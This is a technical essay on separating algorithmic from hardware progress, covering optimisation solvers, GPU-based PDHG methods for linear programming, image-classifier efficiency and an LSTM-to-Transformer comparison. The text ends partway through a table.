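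The solution time fell by a factor of about 200 in roughly ten years, but this speedup cannot sensibly be divided between software and hardware. The new machine had eleven times as many cores as Bliek had threads, and it could hold the whole problem in memory. Neither advantage would have helped without a program written to use it. The same program could not have loaded the problem on a PC from 2001, so the compute-equivalent gain at that budget is undefined.

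More cores have also changed which method is best. Most of the work in a barrier step is one large calculation that many cores can share. The simplex method takes a long series of small steps, each depending on the one before. Bixby reported in 2012 that programmers had parallelised barrier methods very effectively but had essentially no success with the simplex method, so the barrier method was increasingly the best choice for large problems. A parallel simplex method now exists, but it can make good use of only a few cores.

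The crossover at the end of the barrier method has the same weakness. Suppose it takes 20% of the total time on one core, and eight cores speed up everything else eightfold. The other 80% shrinks to 10% of the original time, and crossover then takes two-thirds of the new total. No one computed an exact corner solution for zib03 until 2021.

In integer programming, hardware has gained cores while new algorithms have left less work for them to share. Cores help mainly by working on different nodes of the search tree at the same time, while cutting planes and most other new methods reduce the number of nodes. The old solvers needed only one node for two of the 339 test problems, and the new ones for 25. Koch and colleagues therefore describe progress in hardware and algorithms as "to a certain extent now non-synergistic", which they say was not so in the past.

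Of the 13 hardest problems, which each took the new solvers more than half an hour, four ran faster on one core than on eight. In these cases, the solvers spend most of their time on a difficult linear program at the start. A solver with eight cores can run several methods on it at once, but they compete for memory access and slow each other down. This is the opposite of what we would expect under strong co-adaptation, because developers kept improving methods that leave many of the new cores idle.

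As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, because those chips suit dense tables of numbers and the tables in most planning problems are mostly zeros. That has since changed, and a recent survey, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, lists graphics processors among the field's latest advances.

### Tuning to the test problems

Developers compete on MIPLIB and similar collections, and tune their solvers on the same problems that researchers later use to measure progress. Koch and colleagues say this clearly favours the new solvers and may exaggerate the gain. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch make the same point about the number of unsolved MIPLIB problems. That number fell from 134 to 103 for the 2010 collection in the 15 months after May 2011, partly because developers were working on those problems and partly because computers were getting faster.

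Using a virtual best solver adds another bias. For each integer program, Koch and colleagues took the better result from two old solvers but the best of six runs from new ones, because they ran each of three new solvers with one thread and again with eight. Solvers of the same generation can differ a thousandfold on a single problem. On MIPLIB 2017, choosing the best solver for each problem solves more problems in two seconds than choosing the worst does in four hours. With that much variation, the best of six runs will usually beat the best of two even if the solvers are equally good.

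The choice of problems is harder to correct for. People tend to submit a problem to a collection because it gave their solver trouble, which leaves room for a large improvement. They also write their models in forms that current solvers can handle, so a collection from 2017 may contain formulations that nobody would have tried in 2001. Koch and colleagues saw no significant difference in speed-up between problems from the 2010 and 2017 collections, but this is only mildly reassuring because developers had tuned their solvers on both.

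Problems that no developer had seen would give a cleaner measurement. Koch and colleagues added three energy-system models from their own research that had not appeared in any benchmark. But all three are linear programs, and the tuning they worry about is mostly for integer programs.

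## Linear programming on graphics processors

None of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs) in 2020, but by 2026 several did. For linear programs, these solvers mostly use a different algorithm on GPUs, one that usually performs worse than the established methods on an ordinary processor. New hardware has therefore changed which algorithm is worth using.

### Why the established methods suit GPUs poorly

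A GPU has thousands of small cores arranged in groups, and all the cores in a group carry out the same instruction at the same time on different data. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 7,296 cores for high-precision arithmetic. To use them all, a program needs thousands of similar calculations that don't depend on one another.

The simplex and barrier methods offer few of these. Both repeatedly solve large systems of equations by factorization, which turns a system into simpler ones that a solver can work through one unknown at a time. A tiny example of such a system is

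2u = 4, u + 3v = 11, 2v + w = 10.

The equations have to be solved in order. The first gives u = 2, the second then gives v = 3, and the third then gives w = 4, so three cores would be no faster than one. Larger systems contain some unknowns that don't depend on each other, but Gurobi stated in 2023 that linear programs don't allow "nearly that level of parallelism".

Factorization also takes up memory. Lu and Yang (2023) point out in *cuPDLP.jl* that the factors often contain many more non-zero numbers than the original matrix, so a solver can run out of memory even when the problem itself fits easily.

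### Quantities and prices

The primal-dual hybrid gradient method, or PDHG, never solves a system of equations. It gives every requirement a price and adjusts quantities and prices in turn. To minimise the cost c·x subject to Kx ≥ q and x ≥ 0, each iteration calculates

x′ = max(0, x − τ(c − Kᵀy))

y′ = max(0, y + σ(q − K(2x′ − x))).

In the diet of potatoes and beans, x is the number of bags of each food and c is the cost per bag. The required units of each nutrient are q, and y is a price per unit of each nutrient. The matrix K lists how much of each nutrient a bag contains, and Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The first formula increases the quantity of any food whose nutrients are worth more than it costs. The second raises the price of any nutrient in short supply. The numbers τ and σ set the step sizes.

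The requirements are again 2p + b ≥ 4 and p + 2b ≥ 4, and each bag costs $1. Steps of τ = σ = ⅓ are small enough to guarantee convergence here. Starting from zero, the first iteration leaves the quantities at zero and raises both prices to 4/3. In the second iteration, the three units of nutrients in a bag are worth $4, $3 more than its cost, so each quantity rises by ⅓ × 3 = 1 bag. The price update uses 2x′ − x, which is two bags of each food. These contain six units of each nutrient, two more than required, so each price falls by ⅓ × 2 = ⅔.

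| Iteration | Bags of each food | Price per unit of each nutrient |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The third iteration reaches the exact solution because these step sizes happen to suit the problem. With steps of 0.1, the error would shrink by only about 5% per iteration near the solution, so each further correct digit would take about 50 iterations. A barrier method roughly doubles the number of correct digits with each iteration once it is close to the solution. If the price update used x′ instead of 2x′ − x, with steps of ⅓, the quantities would swing between 1 and 1.67 bags forever.

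Almost all the work in PDHG is multiplying K and Kᵀ by vectors. Each entry of the result is a separate sum, so a GPU can calculate thousands of them at once. PDHG also has no matrix factors to store.

### From PDHG to PDLP

Zhu and Chan published the basic method for image processing in 2008. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient Methods for Saddle-Point Problems* (2013) describes it as useful for some extremely large linear programs but inefficient for linear programming in general.

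Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Large-Scale Linear Programming using Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient*, confirmed how weak the basic version was. They tested it on 383 integer programs from MIPLIB 2017 with the whole-number requirement dropped. Within about 100,000 iterations, basic PDHG solved only 50 to a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁸, while their improved version, PDLP, solved 283. They had used these problems to choose PDLP's settings, but they also kept a separate set for testing.

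PDLP adds preconditioning, which rescales the rows and columns of K so that their entries have similar sizes. Without it, if a diet listed one nutrient in grams and another in micrograms, no single step size would suit both. PDLP also tries longer steps than the theory guarantees are safe, and if a step fails a test, repeats it with a smaller size. It also rebalances τ and σ so that quantities and prices approach the solution at a similar pace.

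PDHG tends to circle the solution, and the average of the points on a circle lies closer to the centre than the points themselves. PDLP therefore compares the latest point with the average and, once the error has fallen far enough, restarts from the better of the two.

PDLP made all this progress on ordinary processors, but Gurobi was still faster on most problems when both used a single thread. PDLP was faster on a few, including a timetabling problem, rwth-timetable, which it solved in 31 minutes while none of Gurobi's three methods finished within an hour. On a linear-programming version of PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, PDLP took 35 seconds for 100,000 pages and Gurobi's barrier method took 7.8 hours. With a million pages, PDLP took 11 minutes and the barrier method ran out of memory. Applegate and colleagues acknowledge that there are better ways to calculate PageRank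 than linear programming.

### The move to GPUs

Lu and Yang released the first GPU version, cuPDLP.jl, in November 2023. It keeps all its data on the GPU, because moving data to and from the main processor is slow. They replaced PDLP's test for when to restart, which required a sequential calculation, with a simpler measure of the remaining error. A C version, *cuPDLP-C* (2023), followed a month later. *cuPDLPx* (2025) uses a newer variant of PDHG, and *D-PDLP* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs.

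Commercial developers changed course quickly. In 2023, Gurobi held that all the evidence counted against GPUs. It released a GPU test version in September 2025, and that November Gurobi 13.0 added PDHG for both CPUs and GPUs. Update 13.0.2 made the GPU version fully supported. COPT, a leading commercial solver from China, also has a GPU version, and NVIDIA has released its own solver, cuOpt, as open-source software. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, from 2026, still cites Gurobi's 2023 statement, by then out of date, as evidence that solvers were not using GPUs.

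Integer programming has changed less. Gurobi uses the GPU only for the first linear program, before the search tree begins.

### The same method on both kinds of processor

Lu and Yang ran PDLP on an Intel Xeon Gold 6248R and cuPDLP.jl on an H100, using the same 383 linear programs. The table gives average solution times in seconds for the unsimplified problems at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Large problems have more than 10 million non-zero entries in K, and small ones fewer than a million.

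| Method and processor | Small (269) | Medium (94) | Large (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDLP, Xeon, 4 threads | 24.0 | 42.9 | 736 |
| cuPDLP.jl, H100 | 8.6 | 14.8 | 111 |
| Gurobi barrier, Xeon, 16 threads | 5.3 | 45.0 | 416 |

The GPU makes the method about three times as fast on small and medium problems and 6.6 times as fast on large ones. (PDLP was slower with 16 threads than with four.) The speedup over the original Julia version of PDLP, from which cuPDLP.jl descends, rises from 4 to 18 as problems get larger. Small problems gain less partly because the GPU has a fixed overhead of about a second.

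In theory, the H100 can do about 100 times as many operations per second as the Xeon, but its memory delivers only about 15 times as much data per second. PDHG does two operations for each matrix entry it fetches, so memory is more likely to limit its speed. The measured speedups are much closer to 15 than to 100.

On the Xeon, the barrier method is much faster than PDLP on small and large problems. PDHG on the H100 is three to four times as fast as the barrier method on medium and large problems, but only without presolve, the simplification that commercial solvers normally do first. With Gurobi's presolve, the barrier method takes 30.7 seconds on large problems and cuPDLP.jl takes 33.9, and over all 383 problems the barrier method is clearly faster. Presolve can also run on GPUs. *GPU-Accelerated Presolving for Linear Programming* (2026) reports that on one set of large problems, presolve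 took an average of 0.73 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 30.4 on a Xeon.

Hans Mittelmann, who runs the main independent benchmarks, reports similar results in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (2025). In October 2025, he compared solvers on 65 linear programs, 16 of them unpublished. PDLP averaged 421 seconds on a desktop Intel i7-11700K and solved 50 problems, while cuPDLP averaged 47 seconds on an H100 and solved 56. The time limit was 15,000 seconds on the i7 and 1,000 on the H100. If unsolved problems are counted as taking the full time limit, using the same limit for both could reduce the ninefold speedup to about sixfold.

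COPT averaged 25 seconds on the i7 and solved all 65 problems. Its GPU version averaged 21 seconds on the H100 and solved 64. The fastest GPU solver was therefore only slightly faster than the fastest solver on a much cheaper desktop processor. These benchmarks don't include Gurobi, CPLEX or Xpress.

The averages hide large differences between problems. For the January 2026 results, *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* calculates that using the best solver for each problem would take less than a third as long as using the best single solver throughout. GPUs do best on very large problems. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that cuPDLP-C solves the huge linear program zib03 in under 15 minutes, compared with 16 hours for a barrier method on ordinary processors. In the March 2026 update of *Benchmarking Optimization Software*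 (2019), Mittelmann tested four GPU solvers on 12 problems with 6 million to 250 million variables, using NVIDIA's newer B200. Together they solved 11 of the problems, but no single solver solved more than eight.

In NVIDIA's own comparison on Mittelmann's problems, at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, cuOpt was faster than a leading conventional solver on 60% of the problems that both solved correctly, and more than ten times faster on 20%. Most of these gains are much smaller than the speedups of more than 5,000 times that NVIDIA advertises for cuOpt.

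### How accurate is accurate enough?

The main objection to these results is that a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is loose. This tolerance limits the combined violation of all requirements relative to their combined size. For a problem with 10,000 requirements of 1,000 units each, it allows a combined violation of about ten units, all of which could fall on a single requirement.

Rothberg (2026), a co-founder of Gurobi, measured how much computation more accurate solutions require in *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods*. He used 43 of Mittelmann's problems and an NVIDIA GH200, which combines a 72-core CPU with an H100 GPU. PDHG ran on the GPU and everything else on the CPU. The last column gives the average of the largest error in each solution.

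| Method | Solved | Relative time | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDHG to 10⁻⁴ | 43 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| PDHG to 10⁻⁶ | 42 | 2.29 | 0.0003 |
| PDHG to 10⁻⁸ | 42 | 3.56 | 0.00001 |
| PDHG to 10⁻⁶, then crossover | 42 | 2.84 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| PDHG to 10⁻⁴, then barrier | 35 | 2.17 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Barrier alone | 42 | 1.16 | 10⁻⁸ |

Starting the barrier method from PDHG's rough solution cut its number of steps to about a third, but running it from scratch was still faster than any of the ways of cleaning up PDHG's answer. Crossover, which finds an exact corner, is hard to avoid in practice. *Using GPUs to Solve LPs* (Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez) reports that most of Gurobi's customers consider a corner solution essential. On one mining problem, rmine25, crossover took most of the total time after PDHG, even at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

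These tests probably understate what PDHG is good for. Rothberg's problems take only a few seconds on average, so there is little time to save. Touretzky and colleagues found that PDHG beat Gurobi's default settings on 72 of 2,633 models in the company's collection, and was more than twice as fast on only 17. But they warn that the collection consists largely of problems that simplex or barrier methods could already solve, since few people build a model they expect no solver to handle. The same selection effect favours established algorithms on established hardware. When a problem's factorization doesn't fit in memory, a PDHG solution accurate to 10⁻⁴ may be the only one available.

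### Dividing the gain

Lu and Yang's results for large problems cover three of the four combinations in a cross-era test, with an ordinary processor as the old machine and a GPU as the new one. Switching from barrier to PDLP on the Xeon makes the solver 1.8 times slower. Moving PDLP to the H100 then makes it 6.6 times faster, so the new combination is 3.7 times faster overall. The missing combination is the barrier method on the H100. By the time cuPDLP.jl appeared, commercial developers had tried without success to use GPUs for the older methods. If the H100 could not speed up the barrier method at all, the entire 3.7-fold gain depended on using the new algorithm and the new machine together.

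Here too, the gain is in time rather than compute. In the 111 seconds that cuPDLP.jl needs, the H100 could perform about 27 times as many operations as the Xeon could in the barrier method's 416 seconds. By that measure, the compute needed for these problems has gone up. If algorithmic progress is defined as a fall in compute, the switch to PDHG counts as a step backwards, even though it saves users time.

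That conclusion doesn't apply to every problem. PDLP's 800-fold lead on PageRank with 100,000 pages was measured on one thread of an ordinary processor, so it is due to the algorithm. The increase from 50 to 283 solved problems is also due to the algorithm, because Applegate and colleagues limited iterations rather than running time.

The barrier method can now run on GPUs too. In March 2024, NVIDIA released cuDSS, a GPU library for solving sparse systems of equations. Touretzky and colleagues used it to run the barrier method on the GPU half of a GH200, and compared it with PDHG on both the GPU and processor halves. On rwth-timetable, PDHG was faster than the barrier method on either half. The GPU improved PDHG's time by 63% and the barrier method's by 50%. If these are reductions in total time, the speedups are 2.7 and 2.0, so combining PDHG with the GPU adds a factor of about 1.3 beyond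 the separate gains from the algorithm and the hardware. On rmine25, the barrier method was faster on either half, and the GPU improved its time by nearly 40%, about as much as switching to a faster conventional processor did. A vendor chose these two examples to show how much results vary, so they can't establish an average.

The barrier method still has trouble with GPUs. *A GPU Interior-Point Solver with Macro-Element Condensation for Equilibrium-Based Plasticity* (2026) identifies the same two obstacles, equations that must be solved in sequence and the memory needed for the factors. As programmers reduce these obstacles, the share of the gain that comes only from combining PDHG with the GPU will shrink, even if neither changes. In 2023 that share may have been the whole gain on typical large problems, but on rwth-timetable it now looks small.

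## Image classifiers and the processors they were built for

A convolutional network recognises objects in photographs by passing each image through a series of layers. In each layer, small grids of numbers called filters slide across the image. At every position, the network multiplies a filter's numbers, or weights, by the values underneath and adds up the results. Early filters pick out edges and patches of colour, and later ones pick out larger patterns such as wheels. During training, a method called backpropagation works backwards from each mistake to calculate how to change every weight. A single image can take billions of multiplications. Most of them don't depend on one another, so GPUs, which suit the simplex method badly, suit this work very well.

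### The hardware lottery

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network that read handwritten zip codes, but most computer vision researchers adopted such networks only after 2012. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames much of the delay on hardware, since ordinary processors could do only a few multiplications at once. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea was better. Convolution and backpropagation won only after decades, once researchers could run them on GPUs.

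The turning point was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in a thousand categories. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that AlexNet closely resembles LeCun's earlier design, and attributes the long gap between the two partly to a lack of efficient computational tools.

Hardware also shaped the network itself. According to the AlexNet paper, reproduced on Tencent Cloud, a GTX 580 GPU had only 3 GB of memory, while ImageNet had enough images to train a network too big to fit. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore put half of the network on each of two GPUs, a split that nothing about photographs requires. The halves exchange data only at certain layers, so in the other layers a filter can use only the previous layer's results that are on its own GPU.

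*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) objects that the winning methods were not arbitrary, because brains and neural networks apply the same principles of learning, adapted to different physical limits. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so it needs sparse connections and slow signals. A GPU has far more power but works well only on dense tables of numbers, so networks for GPUs have large, dense layers, even though many of the weights are probably unnecessary. The post also argues that GPUs aren't an accident, because chip physics limits how much memory fits close to the arithmetic units. It acknowledges overstating this case for effect.

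Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind argue in Computer Architecture Today that when everyone uses the same kind of chip, nobody finds out what an idea that needs a different chip could do. They are answering another objection, that deep learning may have won fairly because it kept improving on bigger machines. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the example of learning rules modelled on the brain, whose sparse, irregular updates make poor use of matrix hardware.

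Both objections are about whether the best ideas won, but for measuring progress it matters more whether the winners fit their hardware. The first objection rests on the premise that they do. If today's networks are general principles adapted to GPUs, part of their advantage may exist only on GPUs. It is much harder to say how well the losing ideas would have done on chips designed for them, and Hooker concedes that such alternative histories are difficult to model.

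### Matching AlexNet with less compute

The best-known measurement of progress in this field, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), compares later networks with AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet photographs, after which its top five labels included the correct one for 79.1% of test images. Mostly by running public code, they worked out how much training 15 other networks needed to reach the same accuracy. The table gives some of the results, with a multiplication and the addition that follows it counted as one operation.

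| Network | Year | Epochs needed | Billion operations per image | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

EfficientNet-B0 can be trained to match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, because it needs about half as many operations per image and less than a twentieth as many epochs. The compute needed to match AlexNet therefore halved every 16 months over seven years. The original version of Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period.

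This is close to Christiano's match at the old budget. Designers built some of the newer networks, such as MobileNet, for the small computers in phones, as Christiano would have wanted.

Two of the most influential designs save little or no compute in reaching AlexNet's five-guess accuracy of 79.1%. ResNet-50 needs 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet, and VGG-11 needs more. But with further training, ResNet-50 reaches 92.9% and VGG-11 reaches 88.6%, and a comparison at 79.1% leaves out those gains. Measuring the savings at ResNet-50's higher accuracy would require scaling up AlexNet until it matched, which might take an enormous amount of compute or be impossible. Hernandez and Brown think they underestimate progress for this reason, and that new capabilities might be worth another factor of 100 or more.

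They also tried a harder target, the final accuracy of ResNet-50, and reported a tenfold reduction in training compute over four years and a halving time of 17 months. Those figures don't agree, since a tenfold reduction in four years means halving every 14 months. EfficientNet-B1 took 71 epochs to reach the target, at about 0.7 billion operations per image. If ResNet-50 needed its full 90 epochs, the reduction is about sevenfold, which fits the 17-month halving time.

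Hernandez and Brown were surprised that the two targets gave such similar rates. But they changed the reference algorithm along with the target, so in both comparisons the older network had the compute budget of its own time. The similar rates suggest that progress was steady, but they don't help much in judging whether the gain over AlexNet grows with compute.

The factor of 44 is also sensitive to details. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and if training had stopped there, the saving would have been a factor of 30. Smoothing the schedule for lowering the learning rate often made the newer networks two to four times more efficient, with little effect on final accuracy.

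### A rate fitted to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, avoided choosing a single target. They fitted a formula to the published accuracies of more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers, along with each one's year, training compute and number of training images. In the formula, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and the logarithm of effective compute is

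constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute).

One year of research therefore helps as much as raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or about 1.03, which means multiplying compute by 2.8. At that rate, the compute required halves every eight months. Refitting to random resamples of the data gives an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

The formula adds the effects of year and compute, so it assumes that a year's improvement in the use of compute is worth the same factor at every budget. If some methods help only at large scale, the fit averages their effect across budgets.

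Erdil and Besiroglu find that the halving time depends on the target. Counting only the network's first guess, they estimate 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and 0.67 months for 88%. The sudden drop at 88% probably comes from the data term. With a fixed set of images, the formula puts a ceiling on accuracy that rises slightly each year, and for targets near the ceiling, a small rise in the ceiling saves a huge amount of compute.

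They give two reasons why their rate is faster than Hernandez and Brown's. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, but this explains little, because their own formula still gives a halving time of under eight months at that accuracy, where about 63% of first guesses are right. The second is that newer software libraries may have helped the retrained networks, but faster libraries shorten running time, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. The difference may be noise, since Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well within the interval. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites both studies.

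Erdil and Besiroglu discuss Christiano's worry about adaptation to new hardware and cite a 2022 experiment by Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy added modern techniques to LeCun's 1989 network and more than halved its error rate without extra compute or data. But a tiny Vision Transformer, a newer kind of image classifier, did badly with the same compute as the 1989 network. So some of the progress since 1989 would have helped at the time, but one of the most successful recent designs would have been of little use.

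### Operations and running time

Both studies measure compute in arithmetic operations. *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications* (2016) found that running time rose linearly with the number of operations. Designers then began to choose networks for their low operation counts, and the counts stopped being a good guide to running time. *Neural Architecture Design for GPU-Efficient Networks* (2020) found that running time on a GPU depended on neither the number of operations nor the size of the network.

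The main cause is the depthwise convolution. Each filter in a layer produces one channel of its output. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter combines all the channels of the previous layer, so a layer with 256 channels in and 256 out takes 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 operations per position. A depthwise filter uses only one channel, so 256 of them take 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 operations per position. A second step mixes the channels at each position, using 256 × 256 = 65,536 operations. Together the two steps take 67,840 operations, almost nine times fewer than the ordinary layer.

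But a depthwise filter does little arithmetic on each value it fetches. Each value takes part in 2,304 multiplications in the ordinary layer and only nine in the depthwise step, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. Depthwise filters also use little of the matrix hardware in Google's TPU chips, which multiply numbers in a grid of 128 rows and 128 columns. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) calculates that a 3 × 3 depthwise filter can use at most nine of those rows. *LowFormer* (2024) compared small test networks and found that ordinary convolutions ran about as fast on a GPU as depthwise ones, despite having four to six times as many operations.

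ResNet-50 uses ordinary convolutions, and EfficientNet-B0 uses depthwise ones. When EfficientNet-B0 came out, the two had similar accuracy, with first guesses that were right about 76% and 77% of the time. ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion operations per image, 10.5 times as many as EfficientNet-B0's 0.39 billion. The paper that introduced the newer design, *EfficientNet* (2019), rounds this ratio to 11. But EfficientNet-B0 was about 5% slower on an NVIDIA P40 GPU. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) reports 536 images a second for ResNet-50 and 510 for EfficientNet-B0. On a newer GPU, the V100, EfficientNet-B0 was about 1.5 times as fast as ResNet-50. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reports 3,702 images a second for EfficientNet-B0 and 2,537 for ResNet-50.

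*On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) explains such differences by comparing a network's actual running time with the time it would take if the processor always ran at full speed. On the V100, ResNet-50 performs about 10 trillion operations a second and EfficientNet-B0 only about 1.5 trillion, so the newer network loses nearly all of its advantage because much of the chip's capacity sits idle.

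We can restate Hernandez and Brown's result in GPU time. On a Titan Xp, *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018) measured 0.15 milliseconds per image for AlexNet, 0.53 for MobileNet v1 and 1.34 for ResNet-50. If training times are in the same proportion, MobileNet's saving over AlexNet falls from 11 times to (90 × 0.15)/(11 × 0.53), or about 2.3 times. The same test has no time for EfficientNet-B0, but scaling from ResNet-50's time with the P40 and V100 results gives a saving of two to four times instead of 44. This rough estimate combines several benchmarks and leaves out improvements in GPU software since 2012, but most of the 44-fold saving in operations seems to disappear when we measure GPU time.

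On other machines, the saving in operations does reduce running time. *EmBench* (2019) found that MobileNet v2 ran 16.3 times faster than a ResNet on a phone processor. So a rate of progress measured in operations may be about right for phones but far too high for the GPUs on which researchers train their networks. It might also be more accurate for the GTX 580 GPUs used to train AlexNet, if they had less arithmetic power for each byte of memory traffic than newer GPUs. We would need a cross-era test to find out.

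*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design as well as adapt to it. The search technique that exposed the idle TPU rows, for example, is meant to design chips for particular networks. For EfficientNet, it produced a design with smaller grids that depthwise filters can fill, and the network ran efficiently on it.

### Old networks with new training recipes

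Another weakness of comparisons between old and new networks is that the networks are often trained differently. A training recipe covers how long to train, how fast to change the weights, and how to stop the network from memorising its training images, for instance by cropping or blending them. Researchers often train their new network with the latest recipe and compare it with an old network's published result.

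Wightman and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a 2021 training recipe, without changing its design. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.4%, level with EfficientNet-B2 under the same recipe. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues raised the larger ResNet-200 from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only the training, and to 83.4% by also making two small changes to the design. They then built a family of resized networks called ResNet-RS. The table shows what the EfficientNet design saves at three levels of accuracy. A value below 1 means EfficientNet is slower.

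| ResNet | EfficientNet | Saving in operations | Saving in time, V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, old recipe (76.1%) | B0 (77.0%) | 10 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50, 2021 recipe (80.4%) | B2 (80.4%) | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-RS-350 (84.0%) | B6 (84.0%) | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Training the 2015 design with a better recipe cuts the newer network's apparent tenfold advantage to fourfold, and on a GPU it puts the 2015 design ahead. Comparing a new network with an untuned baseline therefore credits the design with gains that come from the recipe. Those gains still count towards total progress, because a training recipe is an algorithm too, but a study can miss them if it trains every network with the same recipe. Hernandez and Brown trained nearly all their networks with similar settings, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu used the original results and left out retrained versions. This difference may explain the faster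 rate of progress that Erdil and Besiroglu found better than the two reasons they give.

Some of the recipe's benefit depends on more compute. To reach 80.4%, Wightman and colleagues trained for 600 epochs instead of the older recipe's 90. Their lowest-compute recipe, with 100 epochs and smaller images, uses a little under 60% of the older recipe's operations and still reaches 78.1%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore required no extra compute.

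The rest comes from methods that help only in long training runs. One of them, stochastic depth, randomly skips layers during training. It raised accuracy from 79.9% to 80.4% in the 600-epoch recipe but lowered it from 78.1% to 77.6% in the 100-epoch one. Longer training alone doesn't help either. When Bello and colleagues extended ResNet-200's training to 350 epochs, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.8%, and the extra epochs helped only after the team added methods to prevent memorisation.

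Training both networks with the same modern recipe doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 scored 79.9% and DeiT-S 79.6% with the first recipe, while DeiT-S scored 80.4% and ResNet-50 79.2% with the second. When each network uses its own recipe, DeiT-S scores half a point higher, but switching recipes changes either network's score by more than that.

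## From LSTMs to Transformers: a gain that grows with compute

A language model learns to predict text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge collection of documents, and each error slightly changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. In the mid-2010s the best language models were LSTMs. Transformers, introduced in 2017, have since replaced them almost everywhere.

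Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes to measure how much compute the switch to Transformers saved. They posted the study in November 2025 and have since revised several of its numbers. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute in one comparison and about a thirtieth in another with a larger budget. If that trend continues, most of the gain at 2023 compute budgets would depend on their large size.

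### How the two networks read a text

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one token at a time and has a fixed number of memory values. At each token it calculates gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of an old value to keep, and the input gate sets how much new content to add:

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × new content.

If the old value is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the new content is −0.5, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67. A third gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network can use. To use information from the start of a long text, the network has to retain it through hundreds of these updates.

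A Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token in the text. Its attention mechanism compares the current token with all the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and uses those weights to average their contents. It can therefore retrieve a name from 500 tokens ago as easily as one from the previous sentence, although the number of comparisons grows with the length of the text.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compares LSTMs and Transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as the Transformers did but fell behind on later ones. This may be why Transformers gain more from extra compute, since a larger network can find more patterns in distant text only if it can still access that text.

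### Loss and scaling laws

Researchers measure prediction errors by the loss, which is −ln(p) averaged over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 to 1 in 81. Because text is partly unpredictable, no model can reach a loss of zero. Gundlach and colleagues put the lowest possible loss for their web text at 1.9, which corresponds to about 1 in 7, and call it irreducible.

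A scaling law describes how the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. For a network trained with C FLOP, it has the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

The left side is the excess loss, A is a constant and α is the exponent. A larger α means the excess loss falls faster as compute grows. When α is 0.1, for example, halving the excess loss takes about a thousand times as much compute.

### Small gains from single components

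Before comparing LSTMs with Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues measured the contribution of smaller inventions. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Then they compared the compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Saving in compute |
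|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling of values) before each step | Normalisation after each step | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
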